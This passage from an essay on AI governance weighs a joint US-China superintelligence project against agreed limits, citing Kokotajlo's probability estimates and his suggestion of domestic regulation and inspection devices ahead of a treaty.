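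The advantages of a joint project matter most between the United States and China, but they are the two countries least able to set one up. A project among American allies would be easier, but those countries are not racing each other to superintelligence, and the Chinese government might see the project as the American bid for dominance under an international name. Common limits are a more realistic aim for the United States and China, perhaps together with joint safety research of the kind a CERN for AI could do.

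Even agreed limits on AI are unlikely. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which he expects would slow Chinese ones too, and then invite China to do the same. Regulating American companies and developing inspection devices can both begin before there is a treaty.
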